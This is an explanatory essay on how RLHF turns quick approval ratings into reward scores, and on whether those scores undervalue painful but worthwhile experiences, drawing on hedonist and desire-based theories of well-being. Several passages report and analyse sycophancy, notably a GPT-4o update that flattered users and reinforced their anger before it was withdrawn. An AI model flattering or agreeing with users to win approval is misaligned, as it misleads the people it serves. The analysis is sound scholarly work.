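# Why maximizing user satisfaction may misrepresent what people actually value

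## How approval ratings become a training target

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model that has only learned to continue text makes an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further, partly on human approval. People compare two responses and mark the better one, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, usually within seconds or minutes of reading. These ratings are quick to give, and they cover tone, tact and taste, which can't be checked against an answer key. Critics object that the ratings record satisfaction, which can misrepresent what people value, especially when something worth having feels bad at the time.

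Suppose a widow writes to an assistant a few weeks after her husband's funeral and asks how to stop hurting. One response soothes her and suggests ways to take her mind off the loss. Another gently tells her that the pain may last a long while and asks what he was like. A student stuck on a physics problem wants the answer, and the assistant could give a full solution or one hint that leaves the student with another half-hour of work. A reader with a free evening asks for a story, and the assistant could write a warm, easy one or a hard, disturbing one that is less fun to read but might be remembered for years.

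The soothing reply, the full solution and the easy story are probably more likely to get an immediate thumbs-up. Whether they also serve the person worse depends on the case. The soothing reply may help the widow get a night's sleep she badly needs, and a lot of difficult fiction isn't worth the effort.

### From choices to scores

The standard method for training a model on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace RLHF from its early use on control problems to its adoption for language models in 2019. The process starts with a model already trained on good example answers. For each of many prompts, the model produces two responses and a rater chooses one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt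 and a response and outputs a single number. The assistant then writes responses, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Crowdworkers rate responses by interpreting guidelines that developers write on aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, as Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The rating forms vary, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, ChatGPT users have seen two answers side by side, and many products offer only a thumbs up or down. Lambert says that in practice almost everyone trains on paired comparisons and records only which response won.

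The reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each response an even chance of being chosen, and raising A's score moves the probability of choosing A toward 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The formula also works in reverse, turning the proportion of raters who choose a response into a score gap. If 70% of raters choose the soothing reply to the widow over the candid one, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

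The formula infers how much better a response is from how many people chose it, ignoring how strongly they preferred it. It gives the same 0.85 whether seventy raters slightly prefer a comforting response that thirty find hollow, or the seventy feel strongly and the thirty hardly care. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual procedure treats disagreement as noise around a common truth. This treats the thirty as mistaken, when they may have wanted something else.

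When there are more than two responses, a fully flexible reward model with unlimited data ranks them by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the other options on offer. Suppose a hundred readers rank three stories. Sixty put the hard story first, the easy one second and the dull one last. The other forty put the easy story first, the dull one second and the hard one last. The hard story beats each rival by 60 to 40, an average of 60%. The easy story loses to the hard one by 40 to 60 but beats the dull one by 100 to 0, an average of 70%. The easy story therefore gets the highest score, although most readers prefer the hard one.

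Halpern and colleagues relate this to a classic complaint about the Borda count, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. This disadvantages challenging art, along with other divisive work such as broad comedy. The effect also depends on how developers handle the votes. Some replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the scores, in which case the hard story would rank first.

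### From scores to behaviour

If developers simply pushed for the highest score, the assistant would learn to give the top-scoring response every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the point with a vote of 51% to 49%: with nothing to restrain the training, the 49% disappear. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) files this outcome under "preference collapse". Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the target becomes

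average score − beta × (divergence from the original model)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities depart from the old ones, and beta sets how heavily training penalizes that departure. The smaller beta is, the weaker the penalty.

For two responses the best solution takes only a few lines. Let q be the original model's probability of giving the soothing reply, p the new probability, and gap the difference in score. Training looks for the p that maximizes

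p × gap − beta × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + gap/beta. In other words, training multiplies the original odds of the soothing reply by exp(gap/beta). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the general version, which multiplies every response's original probability by exp(score/beta) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the original model gives the two replies equally often, the shares after training are these:

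| Raters who chose the soothing reply | Its share at beta = 1 | Its share at beta = 0.5 | Its share at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

At beta = 1, the assistant gives each reply as often as raters chose it. At beta = 0.1, the candid reply that 30% of raters chose appears in only about two of every ten thousand conversations, so a modest majority preference determines almost every reply. Rafailov and colleagues used beta values in this range, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing text, in a method that skips the separate reward model but aims at the same optimum.

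The even start is a simplification. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the original model very often gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response. If the soothing reply starts at 1%, a 70% majority raises it to only about 2% at beta = 1, but to 98% at beta = 0.1. The starting point can therefore suppress a majority preference as well as exaggerate one, even if the reward model captures the raters' choices perfectly. Developers can reduce this distortion, but not remove it, by stopping training before the model reaches the optimum.

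Sharpening is sometimes desirable. Rafailov and colleagues observe that nobody wants a model to repeat a common misconception in half of its answers because half of the population believes it. When the majority is right, near-uniform output is the goal. It becomes a problem when the majority and the minority need different things, or when the majority chose for a bad reason.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the original model's responses to a prompt, the trait is positively correlated with exp(score/beta), where a smaller beta means heavier optimization pressure. Under light pressure, soothing replies become more frequent if they score higher on average than candid ones. Under heavy pressure, extreme scores matter more, so a few outstanding candid replies could in principle reverse the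 drift. In both cases, optimization amplifies a bias already present in the scores. If the system learns its scores from human choices, those choices are the place to look for the source of the bias.

Commercial developers combine user approval with other training signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules, and whether users like the responses. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. But it turned out to be markedly sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them to please them, whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment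 was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. How much immediate approval shapes an assistant therefore depends on its weight relative to the other signals, which outsiders rarely know.

### Three gaps between a rating and what a person values

A rating can miss what a person values because it comes too early. The student's half-hour of effort may pay off in next week's exam, long after the chance to give a rating has passed. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that a narrow focus on immediate preferences favours instant gratification over long-term welfare. *Position* (2026) points out that platforms also rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or knew, or helped with the problem that prompted it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI conceded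 that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Early ratings can miss slow benefits of every kind, however, including many that are pleasant throughout.

Ratings can also miss the difference between how an experience felt and what it was worth, even when a person judges both at the same time. On finishing the hard story, the reader might find it both unpleasant and good, but a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot record both judgements. Lambert describes a reward model as combining helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number, which also reflects the rater's culture and the design of the form. Lambert and colleagues trace the hope of measuring every good on a common scale back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose "hedonic calculus" assumed that everything in life could be measured this way. They also cite the economist Albert Hirschman's objection that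 people have preferences about their own preferences. The student may want the answer and also wish not to be the sort of student who wants it. A record of which response won does not show which of these wishes determined the choice.

Paid raters compare replies to messages about a bereavement they have not suffered, and their choices shape the replies that bereaved users receive. Lambert lists as an open question whether judgements made at work carry over to the people who use the product. Even trained raters differ a good deal. Xiao and colleagues cite two projects from 2022 in which raters disagreed with one another, or with the researchers, at rates of 23% and 37%.

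The gap between rater and user does not obviously favour comforting replies. A candid reply doesn't hurt a paid rater, who isn't the one grieving, and the guidelines may ask which reply is more helpful rather than which is nicer to read. The widow is the right person to judge the reply, but she rates it when relief matters most to her. Evidence about one kind of rating therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

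### Random error, systematic bias and the charge

All ratings contain error, much of it harmless, and the direction of an error matters more than its size. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, suppose 60 would, on reflection, value a candid reply more than a soothing one. If a fifth of all clicks were random, the candid reply would still get 58% of them, and more ratings would confirm its lead. But if no clicks were random and 20 of those 60 people chose the soothing reply because the candid one hurts to read, the soothing reply would win by 60 to 40. More ratings would only measure that misleading result more precisely. An assistant that initially gave both replies equally often, trained on these ratings with beta = 0.1, would give the soothing reply 98% of the time.

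A meaningful negative experience is one that is unpleasant at the time but that the person has reason to value. The charge against approval ratings is that when two responses to the same request would do a person equal good, and only one works through such an experience, training on immediate approval gives that one a lower score on average. The responses must answer the same request because only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the training. They must do equal good because otherwise the painful one might rightly score lower because it was worse.

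Much of the evidence offered for the charge shows only that quick approval is a flawed measure. If raters overrate long or confident answers, their ratings are inaccurate, but that need not hurt grief, effort and difficult art more than anything else. A preference for cheerful words would not be enough to support the charge either. Christian and colleagues found that reward models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but the pattern reversed when the prompt had a negative slant.

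The withdrawn GPT-4o update only partly fits the charge. Approval data probably helped produce a model that flattered people, but by OpenAI's own account, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. People apparently approve of some responses that leave them feeling worse, as long as the model sides with them. A bias toward agreement can therefore coexist with bad feelings, and would not by itself support a charge about unpleasant experience.

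The words "equal good" still need a standard. Philosophers have proposed three main standards for well-being, meaning how well a life is going for the person living it. According to hedonism, well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. According to desire theory, it consists of getting what one wants, or what one would want under stated conditions, such as being fully informed. According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them.

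## The case for trusting satisfaction

The most direct defence of approval ratings is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain count. If this is right, a response can benefit its user only by improving their experiences, now or later, and nobody has more direct access to those experiences than the user. A thumbs-up is then rough evidence of whether the response did the user good.

Hedonists can recommend a painful choice, but only if it leads to enough pleasure, or prevents enough pain, later. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), told readers to add up the pleasures and pains an act produces at first and those that come later, then weigh the pleasures against the pains. A candid reply hurts the widow, but it may bring relief once she stops fighting her grief, or closeness when she talks about her husband with people who knew him. The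 student's frustration leads to mastery, which is pleasant to have and may make the exam less miserable. A disturbing story may give its reader an uneasy evening, followed by years of enjoyable thought and conversation.

John Stuart Mill thought Bentham's accounting of pleasure left out quality. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued that some pleasures, chiefly those of the intellect and imagination, are better in kind than others, whatever their quantity. His test was the preference of people who know both kinds well, so approval remains the standard, but many people's approval doesn't count. By that test, someone who has never finished a difficult novel isn't qualified to judge whether difficult novels give better pleasures than easy ones, while a count of thumbs-up clicks weights everyone's opinion equally.

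In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it finds desirable at the time, and he held that nobody else can overrule that judgement. He had much less confidence in people's comparisons of that feeling with past or future ones, because memory and imagination distort them. On this view, a user's quick rating would be strong evidence of how the last few minutes felt, but weak evidence of whether the conversation will help with next week's exam.

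### Being pleased that something is so

Hedonism has fewer defenders now. Bramble (2016) is one, and lists Fred Feldman, Roger Crisp and Ben Bradley as others. An old difficulty for them is that a hot bath, a good joke and a finished proof seem to have no feeling in common. Feldman (1997) pointed out in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* that if only one uniform sensation of pleasure is good, and no such sensation exists, then nothing good has ever happened.

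His solution is attitudinal pleasure, which means being pleased that something is so. Feldman (2007) explains in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction* that a person can be glad about a fact, or enjoy it, without any pleasant sensation. The attitude comes in degrees, and displeasure counts as a negative amount. A person's happiness at a moment is the sum of these amounts, including only pleasure taken in a thing for its own sake. Happiness over a period is the integral of this momentary happiness, so both intensity and duration count.

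Using Feldman's arithmetic, a hedonist can count a sad film as pleasant overall. Suppose a viewer is displeased to degree 6 that the heroine is dying, pleased to degree 5 that the scene is true to how people say goodbye, and pleased to degree 4 that her sister is watching with her. The total is −6 + 5 + 4 = +3. She is crying but on balance enjoying herself, much as many people enjoy sad music. The widow could be in a similar state if she is pleased enough that somebody has asked about her husband. The objection to approval ratings concerns experiences that are unpleasant at the time, so on Feldman's view it applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

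Feldman builds his theory of the good life on the same attitude. A review of his *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he has trouble distinguishing enjoying an activity from being pleased that it is happening, because he treats the first as the second. The reviewer takes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone out riding doesn't enjoy the exercise but is pleased to be getting it. Similarly, a student might hate every minute of a physics problem but be glad to be struggling with it. If her gladness counts as pleasure, her thumbs-up accurately reports pleasure, but "pleasure" now includes her opinion that the struggle is worthwhile. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds pleasure with no feel at all implausible and suggests that Feldman give the attitude a feel of its own. The student's gladness would then count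 as pleasure only if it felt like something.

### Satisfaction with a life

L. W. Sumner defends satisfaction without reducing it to pleasure. Feldman places him among philosophers who hold that happiness is satisfaction with one's life as a whole. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner argues that such satisfaction amounts to well-being when it is authentic, which requires it to be informed and autonomous. It is informed if it would survive learning the relevant facts, and autonomous if it is the person's own rather than the result of manipulation or a lifetime of being taught to expect little. This view allows for grief more easily than Bentham's sums do. The widow can have a terrible year and still be satisfied with how she is living through it, whether or not more pleasant years follow.

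Sumner's conditions also help identify which approval to trust. If a novelist delighted by an assistant's praise would stop being delighted on learning that it praises every manuscript, the thumbs-up was never good evidence. But some users already know. Caddy (2026), in *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, reports on people who love constant praise from AI, and the user in the headline plainly recognizes it as flattery. On Sumner's view, it would be hard to dismiss that user's satisfaction as uninformed, even if it looks silly to others. However, his theory concerns satisfaction with a life, and a click after one reply is a very small and possibly unrepresentative sample of that.

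### Who is in a position to know

A defender of approval can argue that users are best placed to judge their own interests, without relying on a theory of well-being. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that outsiders who interfere in their private affairs usually get it wrong. The widow knows whether she slept last night, whether she has already spent the day talking about her husband, and whether she has to be at work at eight, while the assistant may have only one message to go on. The student who asks for the full solution may have three other assignments due. A designer who assumes that she secretly values the struggle is putting a general theory about students ahead of what she knows about her own week.

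Second-guessing users also invites abuse. A company that discounts what its users like can substitute almost anything, including whatever keeps them subscribed, and describe it as what they would want on reflection. Users can refute a false claim about what they like much more easily than one about their deeper values. This worry about paternalism, or steering people for their own good, applies even if approval is inaccurate, because a mediocre measure that users control may be safer than a better one that the company controls.

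The argument supports giving people what they choose, but RLHF trains one assistant on many people's pooled choices, and the candid reply can almost disappear, even for those who preferred it. The argument also doesn't help when the rater is a paid stranger, who doesn't know how the widow slept either. Mill's reasoning supports letting users decide about their own conversations, which is much less than the usual training procedure assumes.

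### A verdict on the whole response

Defenders of ratings can reply that a thumbs-up is a judgment of the whole response, so it doesn't need to record pain and worth separately. A mourner can cry at an answer and still give it top marks, just as people leave a film in tears and recommend it to friends. Training needs only a ranking of responses, and overall ratings provide one as long as raters have weighed the hurt against everything else.

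Ratings also have an advantage over asking people beforehand what they want. Feldman describes a beer-lover who searches for years for a beer with a strange, wonderful taste. When he finds it, it tastes just the same, but he no longer enjoys it. His wish was sincere, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it, while a rating taken after he drank the beer would have shown that he didn't enjoy it.

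Whether people really rate this way is an empirical matter, and a little algebra shows how much hangs on it. Suppose that the score behind someone's choice is

score = overall worth − k × pain felt at the time

where overall worth already includes the pain at its fair cost. The defender's claim is that k is zero. If k is above zero, raters count the pain twice. Take two replies of equal worth, one of which hurts by one unit more. At k = 0 each wins half the time. At k = 0.5 the Bradley-Terry formula gives the painful reply 38% of the choices. An assistant that started out giving both equally often, trained on those scores to the optimum with beta = 0.1, would give the painful reply in fewer than 1% of conversations. The mourner who gives top marks through her tears shows that an overall verdict is possible. She doesn't show that k is zero on average, and a fairly small leak from feeling into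 judgement would be enough to make the charge true.

### The experience machine

The argument so far assumes that a satisfied person isn't missing anything important. The best-known attack on that assumption is Nozick's (1974) *The Experience Machine*. He imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain to give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. You would choose about two years of experiences at a time, and once inside you would believe they were really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse. He argued that they want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that human beings didn't make up.

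In 1989, Robert Nozick added an example that doesn't require his experience machine. An artist takes pride in their work, but critics and friends only pretend to admire it and snicker behind the artist's back. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however good it felt to live. An assistant that praised every poem would put its users in a milder version of the same position.

Most people prefer reality, but that doesn't prove that reality is good for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument from this preference is most convincing as an inference to the best explanation: many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it has value for its own sake. Critics have therefore looked for other explanations, mainly status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

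Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a computer program, and then asked whether they would like to unplug. Some were told nothing about their real lives, some that they were in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, gave first-year students Nozick's original scenario or one of several variants. In one variant, they advised a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made his two possible lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine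 Experiments*, asked American adults online whether they would enter a cleaned-up version of the machine themselves, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own.

| Experiment | The choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Enter Nozick's original machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine, real life unknown | 24 | 54% |
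| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for riches in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, students | Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers, online adults | Enter a cleaned-up machine | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, online adults | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 32% |

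De Brigard's results look like status quo bias. If people cared about reality above all, far more than half should have left the machine for a millionaire's life in Monaco. When he stressed that life outside was nothing like the one they knew, 59% chose to stay. But the groups were tiny, and the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. As Weijers points out, De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original scenario, so nobody can say how much the reversal itself changed their answers. Loyalty may also explain some of what looks like inertia, because leaving the machine means losing everyone you know there. The philosopher Basil Smith criticized this imbalance in 2011.

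By Weijers's own figures, status quo bias plays a modest part. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's original scenario and the version with Boris. Weijers attributes 12 of those points to neutralizing the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that rejected the terms of the story, such as fear that the machine would break down. With the distractions reduced, opinion split almost evenly, and Weijers concluded that the thought experiment is not strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

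Rowland replies that Weijers's Boris was also choosing between very different amounts of pleasure. Someone can think that reality matters in itself and still give it up for a far more enjoyable life. Rowland's version removes the difference in pleasure, and 73 of 81 people chose the real life as best for Boris himself.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. It also argues that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality if they don't have to give up any pleasure for it. Rowland had also asked participants to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most explained why reality matters in itself, which largely answers the first objection. The second is still a good objection, because a choice that involves no loss of pleasure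 can't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

Hedonists also reply that people who judge such cases from outside are troubled by facts that never trouble the person living the life, an argument the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece attributes to Feldman. This may well be true of Boris, but we would also expect it if the facts mattered and Boris didn't know them.

The survey about family and friends supports both sides. Acceptance of the machine rose from 42% to 68% when everyone else had already gone, which a hedonist can easily explain because an empty world is less pleasant. But in both surveys the machine offered convincing, improved versions of the same people, so anyone who stayed out only to keep their real friends wanted something that the experience of friendship couldn't supply.

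The experiments fit best with a compromise that Rowland describes, in which pleasure outweighs the other things that are good for people. Approval would then leave something out, though not much for many people. The machine that Weijers and Rowland described included striving and grief that would have felt entirely real, so what approval leaves out in these cases isn't pain. People's refusal to use the machine is a reason to worry about flattery and illusion, but it is little evidence about whether ratings undervalue painful experiences.

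### What approval would need

Even a strict hedonist needs more than an honest report of how a response felt. Suppose the hint gives the student half an hour at −4, followed by four hours, spread over later weeks, at +1.5, for a total of −2 + 6 = 4. The full solution gives her half an hour at +2 and the same four later hours at +0.75, which also comes to 4. On Bentham's or Feldman's arithmetic, the two responses do her equal good, but a rating that records only the first half-hour puts the solution ahead by three points. The charge against approval can therefore be true even if hedonism is. To avoid this problem, the student has to foresee the later hours and count them when she rates the response, or wait to rate it until they have passed.

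For approval to be enough, the rating would also have to come from the person who lives with the response, and that person would have to stand by it after learning how the response came about. Present pain could count against a response only as much as it should. The training would have to account for people who want something different from the majority. Anything else that matters in a life, such as truth or real friendship, would have to matter little or be reflected in people's satisfaction. Someone could accept all of this and still disagree with a hedonist about a widow whose grief brings no relief, closeness or later enjoyment to anyone. If a soothing reply could spare her that grief without making her less happy later, the hedonist would say that she is right to prefer it.

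## Desire theories and the desires that ratings miss

A desire theorist may disagree with the hedonist about that widow, because people also want things that aren't pleasant. If the widow wants to go on missing her husband, a reply that takes her grief away harms her in one way, even if it leaves her happier. According to desire theory, getting what she wants can benefit her even if she doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out that she got it. Heathwood reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most of the theory's defenders also weight desires by strength, so getting something you badly want does you more good than getting something you mildly want.

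Desire theory suggests the objection that a quick approval rating records the wrong desire. A grieving widow, for example, wants relief, but she may also want not to be someone who feels nothing when her husband dies. Defenders of desire theory disagree about which of a person's desires matter, and each version of the theory would require asking raters a different question.

| Desires that count | Question for the rater |
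|---|---|
| Present desires | Which reply do you want? |
| Informed desires | Which would you want if you knew how each would turn out? |
| A fully informed adviser's desires | Knowing all that, which would you want for yourself as you are today? |
| Global desires | Which fits how you want this year, or your life, to go? |
| Desires about desires | Which of your wishes do you want to act on? |
| Genuine attraction | Which appeals to you, leaving aside what you think you should choose? |

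### What people want now

The simplest desire theory counts whatever a person actually wants as good for her. This is convenient for developers, who already ask people which of two replies they prefer. But it also makes it almost impossible to say how approval ratings could misrepresent what people value. If the widow's present wants determine what is good for her, and her choice reveals what she wants, then her choice can't undervalue anything.

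On this version, a painful experience can be good for someone. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He knows what both would be like and prefers *Lear*, so *Lear* gives him the better evening, although it would be a stretch to call it the more pleasant one. He takes a harsher example from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be euphoric and confused. A reader who picks the disturbing story over the warm one makes a similar choice on a small scale.

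Few philosophers rely on present desires alone, because people often want things they know little about. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be miserable. He adds that someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it. The student may want the full solution because she wrongly believes that she will understand the method once she has read it. The reader may have no wish for a disturbing story because she has never read a good one.

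Checking whether people are glad afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. Parfit notes that he might never regret staying in with *Lear*, and never regret the party if he had gone to that instead. If lack of regret proved that an evening was better, each would be better than the other. His solution is to compare how glad he would be in each case. He might be very glad about *Lear* and only mildly glad about the party. A thumbs-up on a single reply can't provide that comparison, because the user never saw the alternative. In a paired choice, the rater reads both replies but hasn't lived with the results of either.

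### What they would want if they knew

Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at moments when those facts could make a difference, and Brandt counted the desires that survive as rational. In *Well-Being* (1986), Griffin counted toward well-being the desires that people form by appreciating what the desired things are really like.

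These accounts have a problem when becoming fully informed would change the person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a labourer with little schooling whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving hard theorems. That self's desire to prove theorems is a poor guide to what would be good for the labourer. To address this problem, Peter Railton (1986) defined a person's good as what his fully informed self would want his actual self to want, given the actual self's situation.

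Railton's version gives the widow a sensible adviser, her informed self, who knows how both ways of grieving turn out and is no longer in acute pain. The adviser may need neither reply herself, but she might want the widow, who hasn't slept and has to be at work at eight, to get the soothing reply tonight and the candid one next month. The student's adviser knows whether the topic will be on the exam and whether the student will ever use physics again. If neither is true, she may tell the student to take the solution and go to bed.

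Full information can also weaken a desire for something difficult. Many people like the idea of having read a long, bleak novel, but some would drop the plan if they knew how many evenings it would take. On an informed-desire theory, the charge against satisfaction ratings is true only if uninformed people underestimate the benefits of painful things more than they underestimate the costs. There is some reason to expect this of early ratings, but many people who ask for a hint also don't know how little some hints help.

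David Enoch objected in 2005 that desire theorists have no good reason to improve on people's actual desires. We check a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good, correcting the desire looks like an attempt to match a standard of goodness that the theory denies.

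Sobel replies that the correction concerns ordinary facts about what the options are like. Someone who wants a thing only because they misunderstand it wants what they imagine it to be, and an informed desire is more truly a desire for the thing itself. This seems right about the widow. When she asks how to stop hurting, she may be picturing herself as she was before the funeral, but numbness is the only relief anyone can offer her soon.

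### Desires about a life, and about other desires

Parfit doubts that adding up desires works, however well informed they are. He asks you to imagine being injected with an addictive drug. Every morning afterward, you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you satisfy at once because you have plenty of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but going without for an hour would be very painful. Your desire not to be an addict is weaker than your desire for each morning's dose.

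Parfit calls a theory "summative" if it adds up a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the unfulfilled ones. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug. Each morning you have a desire for another dose with a strength of 10, which is fulfilled, and a wish to be free of the drug with a strength of 3, which is not. Each day then adds 7 to your total, and a year adds 2,555. A summative theory therefore implies that the person who injected you did you a favour, which Parfit finds implausible.

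Parfit's remedy is to count only global desires, which concern your whole life, or some part of it considered as a whole. You would globally prefer not to be addicted to a drug, and the morning cravings don't count separately because you took them into account in forming that preference. An assistant could similarly give someone a daily craving for praise and then satisfy it. The user might honestly give every reply a thumbs-up, but nobody ever asks them to rate having become a person who needs daily praise.

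The widow's desire for tonight's pain to stop is local, while her desire not to be someone who feels nothing is closer to global. The student might globally want to become an engineer who can do her own calculations, or might just want to get a compulsory course out of the way, and the two desires favour different replies. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that theories that equate well-being with life satisfaction are really global desire theories. If so, L. W. Sumner's account of authentic satisfaction is closely related to desire theories.

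But global desires are often too general to help choose between two paragraphs of text, and people may form them without knowing what they will involve. For example, a widow might resolve at the funeral to face her grief squarely, before she has spent three weeks barely sleeping. Parfit ignored local desires because the person had already considered them, but the widow had not considered the desires she would have after those three weeks.

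Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work on free will suggests another way to rank desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain desire, and a second-order volition as a wish that a certain desire be the one you act on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The student who wants the answer but wishes she didn't has a milder conflict. Frankfurt was writing about freedom, but a desire theorist could use his idea to ignore any desire that a person would rather not have.

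Parfit shows why this rule fails. Someone in great pain wants it to stop, but would also rather not have that desire, because if they didn't mind the state they were in, it wouldn't be painful. Under the rule, that desire wouldn't count, which implies that the pain isn't bad for them. A critic who dismisses the widow's wish for relief because she would rather not have that wish makes the same mistake.

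Frankfurt's narrower idea of a second-order volition does better, since most people in pain are willing to act on their wish for relief. Freud's case is still a problem, because he didn't want to act on that wish, yet his pain was surely bad for him in one way, even if clear thought was worth the pain. Asking raters which wish they want to act on is therefore useful, as long as the other wish still counts.

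### Being moved to act and being attracted

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, would count both local and global desires, whether informed or not. He instead distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it. In the other sense, people want what genuinely attracts them, the things they look forward to or feel enthusiastic about. He thinks only wants of this second kind affect well-being.

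He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man who has worked indoors all morning is longing for a walk when he gets a note from a depressed acquaintance. He visits the acquaintance instead, with a sinking heart. He wanted the visit in the behavioural sense, because he chose it, but only the walk appealed to him.

Heathwood treats Parfit's addict the same way. If the morning injection has no appeal and the addict just finds himself taking it, satisfying the desire does him no good. If he loves it and it has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that it benefits him, much as a new hobby would, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. On this view, a user who enjoys an assistant's flattery, knows that it is flattery and suffers no harm from it would also be better off.

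Economists often prefer the behavioural sense of "desire" because choices reveal desires of that kind, but Heathwood replies that being easier to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare true. The same point applies to reward models, which learn from choices. A rater may choose the candid response out of duty, habit or respect for the guidelines, and the resulting data look the same as if the response had attracted her.

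Heathwood's theory is less helpful to critics of approval than it first appears, because they tend to treat a person's considered wish as the real one. He describes a smoker who resists his cravings for a month. At every moment the smoker does what he most wants to do in the behavioural sense, but he has a miserable month because smoking is what attracts him. Any benefit comes later. Similarly, if the student coolly decides that she ought to work through the problem while longing for the solution, the half-hour itself is bad for her. The hint can benefit her only through later things that attract her, such as being able to do the next problem.

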